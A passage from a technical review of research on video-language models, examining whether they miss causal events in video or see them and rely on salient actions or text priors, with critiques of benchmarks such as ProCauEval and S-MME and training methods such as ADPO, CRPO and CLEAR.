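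But stronger models usually have less room to improve, so a smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean a weaker shortcut. Liang and colleagues also found perceptual uncertainty collapse in the 8B model, so if their measure is sound, the effect isn't confined to the smallest models. None of these experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how much outcome reward strengthens shortcuts in the far larger models that companies now deploy.

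The other reply is that the questions are to blame. In CLEVRER, a model can answer 74% of the counterfactual training samples correctly just by describing the original video. Trying to work out what would happen without the object earns more reward only if the model succeeds more often than that. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions would create the same incentive. Wu and colleagues also blame the imbalance in the data, but they didn't train a model on inferential questions alone with an ordinary outcome reward. If that model's inferential accuracy rose, the mixture of questions would be the main cause of the loss in accuracy. They also didn't compare GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same 1,000 samples, which would show whether the reward harms accuracy more than other training does.

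Liang and colleagues used the same questions and reward for GRPO and BSPO, and changed only how credit was distributed. The difference between the two test sets narrowed under GRPO and widened under BSPO. This is some evidence that how a model learns from its rewards, as well as the questions it is trained on, can affect how much it relies on a language prior.

The claim that outcome reward strengthens the salience shortcut is still an inference from these related shortcuts and from the arithmetic of GRPO. That arithmetic also implies that the same reward would weaken the shortcut if enough of the clips were conflict items, but someone would first have to identify those clips. Rewarding a model for the evidence it cites as well as for its answer would avoid the need to identify them, but it requires annotations of where the cause appears.

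## Whether models miss the cause or see it and do not use it

Showing a model where the cause appears helps only if the model can register the cause. The model misses the cause if the sampled frames leave out the nudge or if its internal features represent the nudge too weakly to affect the answer. It may also represent the nudge well and still write an answer that leaves it out.

Missing frames can't explain every failure. In the *Moment-Video* test, four open models answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly even when their frames contained the evidence. This result doesn't show whether the models failed to see what was in the frames or saw it but didn't use it.

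### Good captions and poor causal judgements

*Perception Without Engagement* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that models see causes without using them. The researchers tested 17 models: GPT-5.1 with and without extended reasoning, and 15 open models with 7 to 38 billion parameters. Their protocol, ProCauEval, uses 500 videos averaging 133 seconds from MECD, a dataset that labels which earlier events caused the final one. A model receives the video and a written list of the earlier events, and selects the ones that caused the final event. The researchers then change the list or the video.

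| Configuration | Events in the list | Video | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veridicality | Real | Real | Select the true causes |
| Plausibility | Real, plus invented causes | Real | Select the true causes |
| Incongruence | Real | Generated clips in place of the causes | "None of them" |
| Deprivation | Real | White frames | "None of them" |
| Diagnosis | No list | Single clips, real or generated | Describe the clip |

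GPT-5 wrote the invented causes. The researchers kept only those that every tested model rated as more probable than the true causes without the video. In the storeroom, such a cause might be that someone overloaded the shelf.

With the video and the list of causes unchanged, the models found 33.9% of the true causes on average. When the list included invented causes, the average fell to 3.8%. (The paper's text gives 2.4%, but its table and its stated drop of 88.7% both imply 3.8%.) When white frames replaced the video, the average rose to 38.0%, and 15 of the 17 models found more of the listed causes than they did with the real video. On average, the models recognised only 19% of the time that a blank video shows no cause. Models in the REVEAL stress tests similarly failed to abstain.

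Liang and colleagues scored perception separately by having the models caption each clip of a cause on its own. A GPT model rated the captions for accuracy and completeness from 1 to 10, and the average was 7.3. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 8.14 on real clips. Yet when generated clips replaced the causes, it answered "none of them" only 8.0% of the time, and it repeated 79.3% of the answers that had previously been correct. The researchers conclude that models perceive the video accurately, but that expectations from the text suppress what they perceive when they judge causes.

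The captions don't establish that much. When a clip is trimmed to the length of the cause, the model doesn't have to find the cause in a longer video. It might describe the nudge when nothing else happens, but miss it among two minutes of other activity. Under the marking scheme, a caption with only minor omissions also scores 7 or 8 for completeness, and in the storeroom example the elbow could easily be one of those omissions.

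The generated clips have another problem. Google's Veo 3 made each one from the written description of the cause it replaced, so the new clip should show the same kind of event in a different-looking scene. For the storeroom, it might show another person nudging another shelf. The researchers accept only "none of them" as correct, because the clip no longer fits the rest of the video. But a model that watched the clip and recognised a nudge would keep its answer, as would a model that ignored the clip. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the video.

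White frames avoid this ambiguity. The results with white frames and with invented causes show that the wording alone can determine a model's answer. They don't show why a model still follows the wording when it is given the real video, since a model that couldn't make out the nudge would also have to rely on the wording.

### Whether reasoning training increases reliance on text

Liang and colleagues also argue that stronger post-training, especially reinforcement learning for long reasoning, makes models rely more on text. When generated clips replaced the causes, the reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and GPT-5.1-Thinking kept an average of 60% of their previously correct answers, against 51% for the standard models. But these groups contain different model families, so comparing related models is more informative. The table gives percentages for each model and for a version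 with more reasoning training.

| Models compared | Switched to invented causes | Kept answer with generated clips | Kept answer with white frames | Recognised that white frames show no cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, then Thinking | 51.7 → 72.9 | 54.1 → 79.3 | 52.5 → 79.3 | 24.6 → 8.8 |
| GPT-5.1, then Thinking | 20.8 → 31.9 | 40.6 → 70.2 | 43.4 → 75.2 | 23.4 → 11.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, then Thinking | 37.1 → 55.8 | 68.6 → 63.8 | 62.1 → 65.0 | 17.2 → 22.0 |
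| MiMo-VL-7B, before and after reinforcement learning | 57.9 → 37.8 | 63.2 → 52.4 | 47.4 → 56.1 | 17.6 → 17.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, then OneThinker | 51.7 → 36.8 | 54.1 → 50.9 | 52.5 → 46.9 | 24.6 → 20.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, then the researchers' own GRPO run | 51.7 → 52.1 | 54.1 → 60.6 | 52.5 → 55.9 | 24.6 → 20.8 |

Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-5.1 became much worse on every measure. MiMo-VL and OneThinker improved on some measures, and the GRPO run, the best controlled of these comparisons, changed the results by only a few points. So some models do show the increase, but training for reasoning doesn't generally cause it.

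Models with higher scores on the unaltered task also switched to invented causes more often, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 17 models. The scoring may explain part of this correlation, because it counts the true causes a model selects but doesn't deduct for wrong ones. A model that tends to select many events will score well on the unaltered task. It will also be more likely to include all the invented causes, and to select the same events again when the video changes.

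### Rewarding answers that depend on the video

As a remedy, Liang and colleagues propose Anti-Distillation Policy Optimization (ADPO). Ordinary distillation trains a model to match the predictions of a teacher model. ADPO instead pushes the model away from a "negative teacher", which is the same model given a damaged copy of the video. Training maximises

J_ADPO(θ) = J_GRPO(θ) + λ · (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t D_KL( π_θ(· | V, q, o_i,<t) ‖ sg[π_θ(· | Ṽ, q, o_i,<t)] )

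Here V is the video, Ṽ the damaged copy, q the question and o_i,<t the part of answer i written before token t. The operator sg holds the negative teacher's predictions fixed during training. Training therefore rewards the model when its predictions with the intact video differ from those with the damaged copy. VideoThinker's repulsive term has a similar form, but the model it pushes away from was trained separately to use the shortcut.

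The paper describes the negative teacher as relying only on prior expectations, which overstates how much the procedure damages the video. The procedure shuffles a fifth of the frames, blanks a fifth, or masks a fifth of each frame's area. Training used 16 frames per video, so shuffling or blanking affects only about three of them.

The table shows results in per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B after training on 20,000 questions from the Video-R1 set, with λ at 0.01 and shuffled frames.

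| Measure | Before | GRPO | ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| True causes found | 36.4 | 41.3 | 43.1 |
| True causes found when the list includes invented ones | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Switched to invented causes | 51.7 | 52.1 | 42.2 |
| Kept answer with generated clips | 54.1 | 60.6 | 47.0 |
| Kept answer with white frames | 52.5 | 55.9 | 43.1 |
| Recognised that white frames show no cause | 24.6 | 20.8 | 32.0 |

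ADPO raised the main score slightly more than GRPO did, and it reduced the reliance on text, which GRPO had increased. The ADPO model chose fewer invented causes but was no better than the GRPO model at finding the real ones beside them (second row). The result also depends on a moderate λ. At λ = 0.04, the share of true causes found fell to 36.2%, about where it had started.

ADPO scored 66.7% on VideoMME, compared with 65.4% for GRPO, and also led on the three other general benchmarks. BSPO, which gives more credit to tokens that depend on the video, reached 68.2% on VideoMME from the same starting score.

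Neither method distinguishes the right visual evidence from the wrong evidence. Suppose the model is evenly split between the jumping and the nudge when it sees the damaged storeroom clip, but favours the jumping by 60% to 40% when it sees the intact one. The KL divergence is 0.02, and it rises to 0.37 if the intact clip moves the model to 90% for the jumping. So ADPO's added term strengthens whichever answer the intact video already favours, and only the reward for a right answer can counteract that.

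### Where the video enters the decision

Tests with captions and altered videos show a model's behaviour only from the outside. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) intervened inside two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, to find out when visual information affects an answer.

The researchers gave each model 16 frames of a video and two sentences in Italian, one true and one minimally altered. In one causal pair, a girl is upset because of a cockroach in one sentence and because of a loud noise in the other. There were 1,600 causal pairs for 100 videos, and equal numbers of pairs about space and time. The researchers counted the full sentence to which a model assigned the higher probability as its choice.

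They then used attention knockout to stop selected words from drawing on the video while leaving everything else in place. In a language model, each token draws on earlier tokens through attention, with a weight that depends on a score for each pair. Attention knockout sets the chosen scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

Adding the video raised accuracy on the causal pairs from 62% with text alone to 81% for Qwen, and from 66% to 81% for LLaVA. Blocking the whole prompt from drawing on the video lowered accuracy by 15.5 points for Qwen and 12.6 for LLaVA, about four fifths of what the video had added. Most of that drop came from blocking the two candidate sentences. Blocking only the instruction lowered accuracy by less than a point, and blocking the words of the final answer made almost no difference. The models therefore took in visual evidence mainly while processing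 the candidate answers, then relied on the visual information in those words instead of returning to the video.

This counts against a strong version of the claim that models bypass the video. Models may use the video largely to confirm that the things an answer mentions are there, since nouns were among the words that lost most when the researchers cut them off from the video. Testa and colleagues suggest that models can often solve causal pairs with common sense and salient evidence from single frames, without following the order of events.

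If that is right, a model could use the video and still get the storeroom wrong, because the frames would support "a person was jumping" much more strongly than "someone nudged the shelf." The causal pairs don't test this directly, because they aren't required to offer two events that both took place. For example, finding the cockroach is enough to reject the loud noise.

### Motion that a model encodes but cannot report

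A model must detect the direction of motion to tell a nudge from an elbow moving away from the shelf. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many models can't report this direction, a failure they call directional motion blindness. In their simplest synthetic videos, one geometric shape moves left, right, up or down across a plain background, and the model chooses among the four directions. LLaVA-Video-7B was right 27.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Across the simple videos and harder versions with photographed objects or backgrounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 53.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 57.3%.

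Measurements inside LLaVA-Video-7B indicate that the model does see the motion, contrary to what the name suggests. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, at several points in the model to predict the direction of motion from its internal features. If the probe succeeds, the direction is easy to extract from those features.

| Point in LLaVA-Video-7B | Accuracy on direction |
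|---|---|
| Output of the vision encoder | 99.8% |
| Output of the projector, which passes visual features to the language model | 96.5% |
| Visual tokens inside the language model | 98.1% |
| Last token before the answer | 95.3% |
| The model's own answers | 27.6% |

A probe on the encoder's output could succeed even if the model itself hasn't computed the direction, because that output covers every frame and the probe could compare the object's position across frames. This objection is weaker at the last token, a single vector in which the model must already have combined information from different frames. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the direction but doesn't connect it to the right answer option, which they call a direction binding gap. The gap also appeared in other models and when the questions had no answer options.

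Training data may explain part of the gap. The researchers estimate that at most 0.91% of the examples in LLaVA-Video-178K, a set of training questions about videos, depend on direction. Fine-tuning on 100,000 of the simple synthetic videos raised accuracy on held-out videos of the same kind to 99.7%. But on videos of photographed objects moving across real backgrounds, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was only 61.0%. The model represented each direction in much the same way as before, but more weakly. When the researchers amplified the component for the correct direction, accuracy on these harder videos rose by 15.5 points. This helps diagnose the problem but doesn't provide a fix, because the researchers had to know the correct answer to choose which component to amplify.

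Their remedy, DeltaDirect, strengthens the signal during training. It averages the change in the projector's features over all *N* positions between neighbouring frames, and trains a small linear layer to predict from it which way the object moved:

δ_t = (1/N) Σ_n (F_{t+1}[n] − F_t[n])

L = L_LM + λ · (1/(T−1)) Σ_t ‖Wδ_t + b − m_t‖²

L_LM is the usual loss on the answer, F_t contains the features of frame *t*, T is the number of frames, and W and b are the parameters of the small layer. The target m_t is an arrow of length one pointing in the object's true direction of motion, which the researchers know because they generated the videos. They discard the small layer after training.

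DeltaDirect raised accuracy from 61.0% to 72.5% on photographed objects against real backgrounds. It reached 64.5% on a set of filmed videos, compared with 58.6% for fine-tuning alone and 43.1% for the original model. Random choice would give 39.7%. The model's average on standard video benchmarks stayed about the same.

Extra training that supervised the projector's output gave 85.9% overall on the synthetic videos, while supervising the last token, where the gap appears, gave 27.7%. This makes the two explanations harder to separate. The model already seemed to have encoded the motion, but strengthening that signal helped most, and a probe can recover a faint signal that the rest of the model can't use.

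### One answer for a clip and its reversal

A model that doesn't use direction should often give the same answer to a clip and to its reversal. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* that Qwen3-VL does this. They built DyBench, a set of 1,507 pairs of clips that share a question but have different right answers. In some pairs, one clip is the other played backwards or mirrored, and in others the same two events happen in opposite orders. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the question correctly for both clips.

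Qwen3-VL-4B answered 65.1% of single clips correctly but only 45.4% of pairs. These figures imply that it got exactly one clip right in roughly 39% of pairs, as would happen if it gave the same answer to both. Its accuracy on the original clips was 76.2%, which implies about 54% on their altered partners. The model may therefore have relied on what usually happens, since doors and flowers open more often than they close in ordinary footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 71.7% of pairs right, and GPT-5.1 got 44.9%.

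To correct this, Du and colleagues train on altered clips as well as the originals. Before training, a text-only model reads each question and its answer, and decides whether mirroring or reversing the video would change the answer. During training, the video model answers the question eight times for the original clip and eight times for the altered one. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, the rewards are:

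R_original = c + 0.3 · c · b̄

R_altered = 0.5 · (b + 0.3 · b · c̄)

For the original clip, c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. For the altered clip, b is 1 if the answer changes when it should or stays the same when it should. The bars mark averages over the eight answers. Nobody has to label the altered clips, because b depends on whether the answer changed, not on whether it is correct.

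This method, Counterfactual Relational Policy Optimization (CRPO), rewards answers to the altered clip separately and trains the model on them directly. GRPO's normalisation therefore doesn't cancel their effect, as it can with Video-R1's bonus for using frame order. Video-R1's method still helped, but less than CRPO did.

| Pairs answered correctly | Before | GRPO | Video-R1's method | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
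| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.4% | 48.2% | 49.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.4% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 58.1% |

CRPO samples twice as many answers per video as GRPO, but that explains only part of the gain. With the 4B model, GRPO scored 50.2% on pairs when it sampled twice as many answers as usual. Scores on VideoMME and MVBench rose by about a point over the original models.

These results are purely behavioural, so they fit either explanation. A model that doesn't register the motion will give the same answer to both clips, and so will a model like LLaVA-Video-7B that registers it but can't connect it to an option. CRPO's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because training could have improved the features or taught the model to use them.

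Mirroring also can't expose the salience shortcut. In a mirrored storeroom clip, the right answer is still the nudge and the most conspicuous action is still the jumping. On a matched clip, a model that always names the jumper would be right in both versions and get the full reward.

### Cutting out the moment of contact

The outcome in the storeroom depends on the moment the elbow touches the shelf. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models register moments like this by adapting an experiment by the psychologists Brent Strickland and Frank Keil. Strickland and Keil cut the instant of contact, such as a foot meeting a ball, from short films. People often reported having seen the missing contact if the film went on to show its result, but were less likely to if it continued with something unrelated.

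For the version with models, the researchers made six variants of each of 20 videos of everyday activities. The contact was either present or missing, and what followed was either the natural continuation, an unrelated segment or a scrambled sequence. A model was then shown one frame of the contact and asked whether that frame had been in the video.

All ten models scored between 50% and 60%, and random answers would give 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored highest, at 60%, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 58%, and Qwen3-VL-32B scored exactly 50%. Human participants answered 80% correctly on a subset of the clips. The models' closeness to chance is more informative than their ranking, which means little because the margin of error around 60% would be about nine points either way, even if a model had answered questions about all 120 variants.

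At face value, this is the strongest evidence here that models miss the decisive moment. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrongly said that missing frames had been there more often than Qwen2.5-VL-72B did, by 30 percentage points. A model with this tendency might name the nudge in the storeroom without having seen it, because a falling shelf suggests that somebody touched the shelf. A correct answer about the cause therefore doesn't prove that the model saw it.

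But to answer the question, a model must both notice the contact and match a single frame to the frames of a video, and results on a second task in the same benchmark suggest that matching pictures is difficult in itself. In that task, models had to identify what happened before or after a given action. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.9% of the time when the options were written descriptions, but only 30.0% when they were sequences of frames. People got only 44% right with the sequences. Chakraborty and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it generally understood the events but often failed to connect them to the right option. In one case it identified option B as correct and then answered C. A model could fail the contact test in the same way even if it had noticed the contact.

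### Larger models and information in words

Most of the models discussed so far are small or come from 2025. *EMBER-Bench* includes several from 2026, and all of them found its questions about household tasks hard. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 61.2% and GPT-6 Sol scored 46.2%, while two people averaged 98.3%. As described earlier, models that identified the relevant past event were no more likely to choose the right next action, although they may have identified the event just by matching the action to a clip.

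Two follow-up experiments address more directly whether models have the information but fail to use it. In one, the researchers gave six models written information along with the video. A log of every completed step raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. Adding notes on what had caused each disruption and what followed from it raised accuracy by another 13.0 points. If the models had simply failed to see the earlier steps, the log should have helped more. But a log of completed steps may not mention a spill or an object that someone else moved, so the notes could have told the models about events they had missed, as well as explaining the causes and effects.

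In the other experiment, the researchers added no information but told three models to consider whether earlier events had changed the situation and still mattered before choosing an action. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 47.0% to 55.0% on the same 151 questions, with 21 answers corrected and 9 newly wrong. Because the video hadn't changed, the model must have had access to evidence that it hadn't used when answering directly. The other two models, both Qwen3.8, showed no significant change. Unused evidence may therefore be a larger part of the problem for strong models, although three models are too few to establish that.

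A model's explanations also wouldn't settle whether its errors are visual or causal. If an explanation of the fallen shelf never mentioned the nudge, a reader could call that a visual error, but the model might have detected the nudge and left it out as irrelevant.

### What each explanation implies for salience

A model needs the video to name the jumper. If it answered from the wording alone, it would be more likely to say that someone had overloaded the shelf, since nothing in the question suggests jumping. ProCauEval's main finding, that models fall back on text, therefore describes a different error. If models take the salience shortcut because they see the cause but do not use it, they must fail in a narrower way, using the video to check what is on screen but not to work out what led to the fall. The attention knockout results fit this explanation, because the visual evidence entered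 mainly through the candidate answers, especially their nouns.

A model can give the same answer because it fails to see the cause, even if it has no bias towards large movements. A model that can't tell left from right may still detect that something large moved, because that requires only a difference between frames, not the direction of movement. The elbow moving towards the shelf would then look much the same as the elbow moving away, and the model would miss the contact. The jumping would still be obvious without its direction, so the model would name it as the cause because it was the only event the model had detected clearly.

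The two explanations call for different remedies. If the nudge is missing or faint, the model needs more frames or stronger motion features, as with DeltaDirect, and rewarding right answers will do little until it has them. If the nudge is clearly represented, more frames won't help much, and the model has to learn which of the visible events to use. Both problems could occur in one clip when the event is as brief as the nudge. Better frames would then reveal that the model picks the jumper even when the nudge is clear.

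## How to tell a salience shortcut from other failures

When a model names the jumper as the cause, the answer alone doesn't show whether it failed to detect the nudge, favored the larger movement or picked whoever was in the middle of the frame. If the answer fits the language prior, the model may have produced it without clearly detecting either person. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the input and see which changes alter the answer.

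### Taking away all or most of the video

*Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how a model processes a full video with how it processes two reduced inputs. The question-only test gives the model the question and options without the video. The salient-clip test adds a few short clips. The paper's method, Counterfactual Long-video Evidence-Aware Reasoning (CLEAR), uses the differences to correct the model's answer.

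To select the clips, CLEAR divides the video into equal parts and gives each part *i* a score:

a_i = (1 / (|Q| · |T_i|)) Σ_q Σ_t A(q→t)

Q is the set of tokens in the question, T_i is the set of visual tokens in the clip, and A(q→t) is the attention from question token q to visual token t. The four highest-scoring clips form the salient view. A clip is therefore salient if the model connects it with the question, whether or not it contains large movements. For the question "Why did the shelf fall?", the top clips might show the shelf instead of the jumper, and one of them might show the nudge.

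The researchers also built a benchmark, S-MME, with 320 questions about videos that average 15 minutes. Each question has a distractor, a wrong answer that seems plausible from part of the input but that the full video rules out. The question and options alone suggest the distractor in 148 cases, and a short clip related to the question suggests it in the other 172. Human annotators chose these clips and checked that the full video supports only one answer. The table gives results as percentages.

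| Model | Text conflicts: right | Text conflicts: chose the distractor | Clip conflicts: right | Clip conflicts: chose the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.4 | 2.6 | 90.1 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 54.1 | 14.2 | 50.3 | 17.9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47.2 | 18.6 | 43.8 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 22.2 | 41.7 | 18.8 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with CLEAR | 28.4 | 34.1 | 24.5 | 39.6 |
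| InternVL3-8B (2025) | 19.8 | 44.3 | 16.5 | 48.0 |
| InternVL3-8B with CLEAR | 24.6 | 38.5 | 18.9 | 42.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B (2024) | 11.1 | 56.8 | 7.9 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B with CLEAR | 14.8 | 51.7 | 10.6 | 56.2 |

On clip conflicts, 57% of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors and 36% of Gemini's fell on the marked distractor. If the questions have four options, 33% of random errors would fall on it. When the open models erred, they chose the distractor clearly more often than chance would predict, while Gemini's rate was close to chance.

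In S-MME, the decisive evidence is always in the video, but it may not be in the sampled frames. The clip-conflict videos average 17.6 minutes, so a model that receives 64 frames gets about one every 16 seconds and may never receive the decisive moment. Liang, Sun and colleagues describe these errors as failures to use evidence that the model has, but they also found that extra frames raised accuracy, while choices of the distractor fell more slowly. Missing frames therefore explain some of the errors, though perhaps not all.

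### Correcting the answer with the reduced inputs

CLEAR needs no training. It takes the model's hidden state, the vector of internal features, at the last token before the answer. It does this for the full video (h_f), the question alone (h_q) and the salient clips (h_s). In the late layers, it replaces h_f with

h_f + α · G_q · (h_f − h_q) + α · G_s · (h_f − h_s)

Here α is 0.15. Each G is 1 if the cosine distance between the reduced input's hidden state and h_f is above 0.15, and 0 otherwise. When both corrections apply, the result is 1.3h_f − 0.15h_q − 0.15h_s, which moves the hidden state away from what the model would have computed with less evidence.

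The two corrections seem to address different errors. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the question-only correction raised accuracy by 3.9 points on text conflicts and 1.6 on clip conflicts, while the salient-clip correction raised it by 2.3 and 4.1. But even the full method's 5.7-point gain on clip conflicts is only about ten questions, and the paper gives no error bars. Some of the percentages can't come from a single run, since 18.8% of 172 isn't a whole number of questions. The researchers also appear to have chosen α by comparing five values on S-MME itself.

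The gains on public benchmarks are harder to dismiss. At 64 frames, CLEAR raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 65.1% to 70.9% on VideoMME and from 46.0% to 52.4% on LVBench. CLEAR took 1.78 times as long as answering directly. Doubling the frames to 128 took 1.86 times as long and reached only 67.0% on VideoMME, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Accuracy also rose from 25.2% to 28.6% on VideoEvalPro, where models aren't given answer options.

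The correction assumes that the full video brings the model closer to the correct answer than the reduced inputs do. A salience shortcut could reverse this. If the top clips show the elbow touching the shelf while the full video leads the model to pick the jumping, CLEAR pushes the model away from the better evidence. If neither reduced input contains the jumping, subtracting them can't remove the model's preference for it.

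### Five stress tests and what happens inside the model

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* covers a wider range of failures. It tests 11 models, from Qwen2-VL-2B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five ways. The table gives percentage scores for people and two of the models.

| Test | What the model has to do | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | GPT-5-nano (2025) |
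|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | Reject a confident but false description of the video | 89.6 | 78.9 | 48.1 |
| Text shortcuts | Report the order of cooking steps after the researchers rearrange them | 94.9 | 69.1 | 24.5 |
| Expected events | Notice shuffled frames, cuts and mixed scenes | 97.0 | 30.6 | 9.3 |
| Combining frames | Keep its right answers when each frame shows only a quarter of the scene | Over 92 | 11 | 35 |
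| Camera motion | Say whether the camera pans, tilts or zooms | 98 | 10–20 | 10–20 |

None of the tests measures whether a model can tell which of two visible actions caused an outcome, so a model could do well on all of them and still blame the jumper. They are more useful for ruling out other explanations, but a low score can have several causes. Every claim in the false-claims test is false, so a model that always disagreed would score 100%. The open models scored 25.7% to 41.0%, which shows a strong tendency to agree but not whether they defer to a confident user or just tend to say yes. The camera scores are also odd. With four options, as in the paper's example, a model that couldn't see the motion at all should score about 25% by guessing, so the models may also favour particular answers.

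According to the abstract, several models give nearly identical outputs for real videos and random noise when the prompt is assertive. The appendix experiment tested only Qwen2.5-VL-7B, comparing its probabilities for the first token of its answer when given a real video and when given noise. The KL divergence between the two was 1.98 with a neutral prompt and 0.10 with a prompt that suggested its own answer. With a black screen instead of noise, the divergence fell from 4.27 to 0.48.

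This comparison may exaggerate the effect. The neutral prompt is an open question about what is happening in the video, so the first token of the answer can vary widely. One example of the assertive prompt lists cooking steps as lettered options, so the first token can vary little, whatever the video shows. The appendix also mentions only one real video for this experiment. The result is good evidence that wording can outweigh the video in one small model, but it is little evidence about the other ten.

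The internal probes test whether a model fails to encode information or encodes it but fails to use it. In the Qwen family, a linear probe distinguished forward from reversed clips with 73.1% accuracy from the vision encoder's output and 67.9% at layer 9 of the language model. At layer 18, accuracy was only 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For camera motion, accuracy was just 39.3% at the encoder and no more than 37% later, compared with 25% for guessing. REVEAL concludes that the model encodes the direction of time and then overrides it, but never reliably encodes camera motion.

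The second conclusion is easier to accept than the first. When a probe's accuracy falls to chance in the late layers, those layers no longer carry the signal in a simple form, but the model's expectations haven't necessarily replaced it. The pattern also differs between models, since Lee and colleagues could still read the direction of an object's motion in LLaVA-Video-7B at the last token before the answer.

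### Six changes to one clip

A test for salience has to compare the jumping and the nudge directly. ProCauEval, for example, replaces or blanks out causes but doesn't vary how conspicuous an irrelevant event is. No published test combines all the changes below.

Suppose a person at the left edge of the frame nudges a shelf, another person then jumps in the centre, and the tilting shelf falls. The possible answers for why it fell are the jumping, the nudge, an overloaded shelf, and "the video doesn't show why". The table shows what a model would answer if all its mistakes had a single source. A model that relies on a position cue would choose either the central action or the last one before the fall.

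| Change | Right answer | Language prior | Cause not seen | Salience | Position cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Doesn't show why | Overloaded shelf, as with the clip | No reason to favour the jumping | No reason to favour the jumping | No reason to favour the jumping |
| Cause hidden, fall kept | Doesn't show why | Overloaded shelf | Jumping, with the same probabilities as before | Jumping, but the nudge becomes less probable | Jumping, but the nudge becomes less probable |
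| Jumper removed | Nudge | Overloaded shelf | A guess, or "doesn't show why" | Nudge | Nudge |
| Order of the actions swapped | Nudge | Overloaded shelf | Jumping | Jumping | Nudge, if the model favours the last action |
| Places in the frame swapped | Nudge | Overloaded shelf | Jumping, unless the nudge is now easier to see | Jumping | Nudge, if the model favours the centre |
| Jumper made less conspicuous | Nudge | Overloaded shelf | Jumping, or a guess if the model now misses both | Nudge more often | Jumping |

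The question-only test identifies the language prior for a single question, much as Blind Gap and Visual Gain do for a whole benchmark, but it can't separate the other three explanations. Removing the jumper doesn't separate salience from position, because it removes both cues. The two swaps and the less conspicuous jumper distinguish them.

A test that hides the cause needs a control, because covering any part of the picture could disturb the model. *TwinPast* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one in its benchmark of paired videos about past events. Masking the decisive evidence reduced the share of pairs that Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash got right from 82.86% to 12.00%. Masking an equal area elsewhere changed the result by at most 3.43 percentage points across 23 model configurations. In the shelf example, the control would be an equally large patch over an empty part of the storeroom.

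Removing the jumper could also raise accuracy by making the video less busy, even if the model hadn't been blaming the jumper. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant images lowered the accuracy of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, even when the models correctly identified the relevant image. Their tests used still images, but a busy video could have a similar effect. An improvement therefore supports the salience explanation only if the model had been choosing the jumping rather than making errors of all kinds. Adding an answer option that describes an action from another video, like EgoGapBench's random-action control, would show how often the model picks an action that isn't on screen.

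Researchers also need to check whether the model saw the nudge, perhaps by asking it separately whether anyone touched the shelf. If it says "no", its video encoder may still have captured the contact. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on ordinary captions and questions, then asked it about changes of playback speed. A probe on the frozen video encoder identified the right answer 86.7% of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 33.7% of the time, about as often as guessing. The model gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed version in 89% of cases. With an open model, researchers could train a similar probe to detect contact with the shelf.

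Mirroring or reversing the clip won't produce the two swaps, so the researchers would have to film the scene again, simulate it or combine separate recordings.

### Measuring salience pull

The last row of the table suggests a simple measure. Salience pull is the rate at which a model chooses the irrelevant action when it is conspicuous, minus the rate when it is inconspicuous:

salience pull = P(chooses irrelevant action | conspicuous) − P(chooses irrelevant action | inconspicuous)

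To test for a salience shortcut, researchers can measure how often the model picks an irrelevant action when that action is conspicuous and how often when it is not. The cause, the question and the options have to stay the same. Subtracting the second rate from the first removes the choices the model would make anyway, for instance because the irrelevant action is in the centre or its description sounds plausible.

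Suppose researchers make two versions of each of 200 clips, one with a person jumping and one with the same person shifting from foot to foot in the same place for the same length of time. Suppose also that a model names that person as the cause in 120 of the jumping versions and 50 of the shifting versions. Its salience pull is 60% − 25%, or 35 percentage points.

Part of this could still come from missing the nudge, since a model that detected only the jumping may guess once the jumping becomes too small to detect. The researchers therefore divide the clips by whether the model could report the nudge in both versions.

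| Invented example | Clips | Blames the person when conspicuous | Blames the person when inconspicuous | Salience pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports the nudge | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 points |
| Model misses the nudge | 100 | 80 | 30 | 50 points |
| All clips | 200 | 120 | 50 | 35 points |

The 20 points are the better estimate of a preference for salient actions. If the model's answer changed from naming the person as the cause to something else on 25 of those 100 clips, and changed the other way on five, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points either way. Even this estimate could be too high, because a question about touching the shelf directs the model to the right place. The model may detect the nudge when asked about it but miss it when asked why the shelf fell.

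Changing the size, speed and duration of the movement together gives a stronger test of whether salience matters at all, while changing them separately would show which of them influences the model's choice.

### Scoring by pairs

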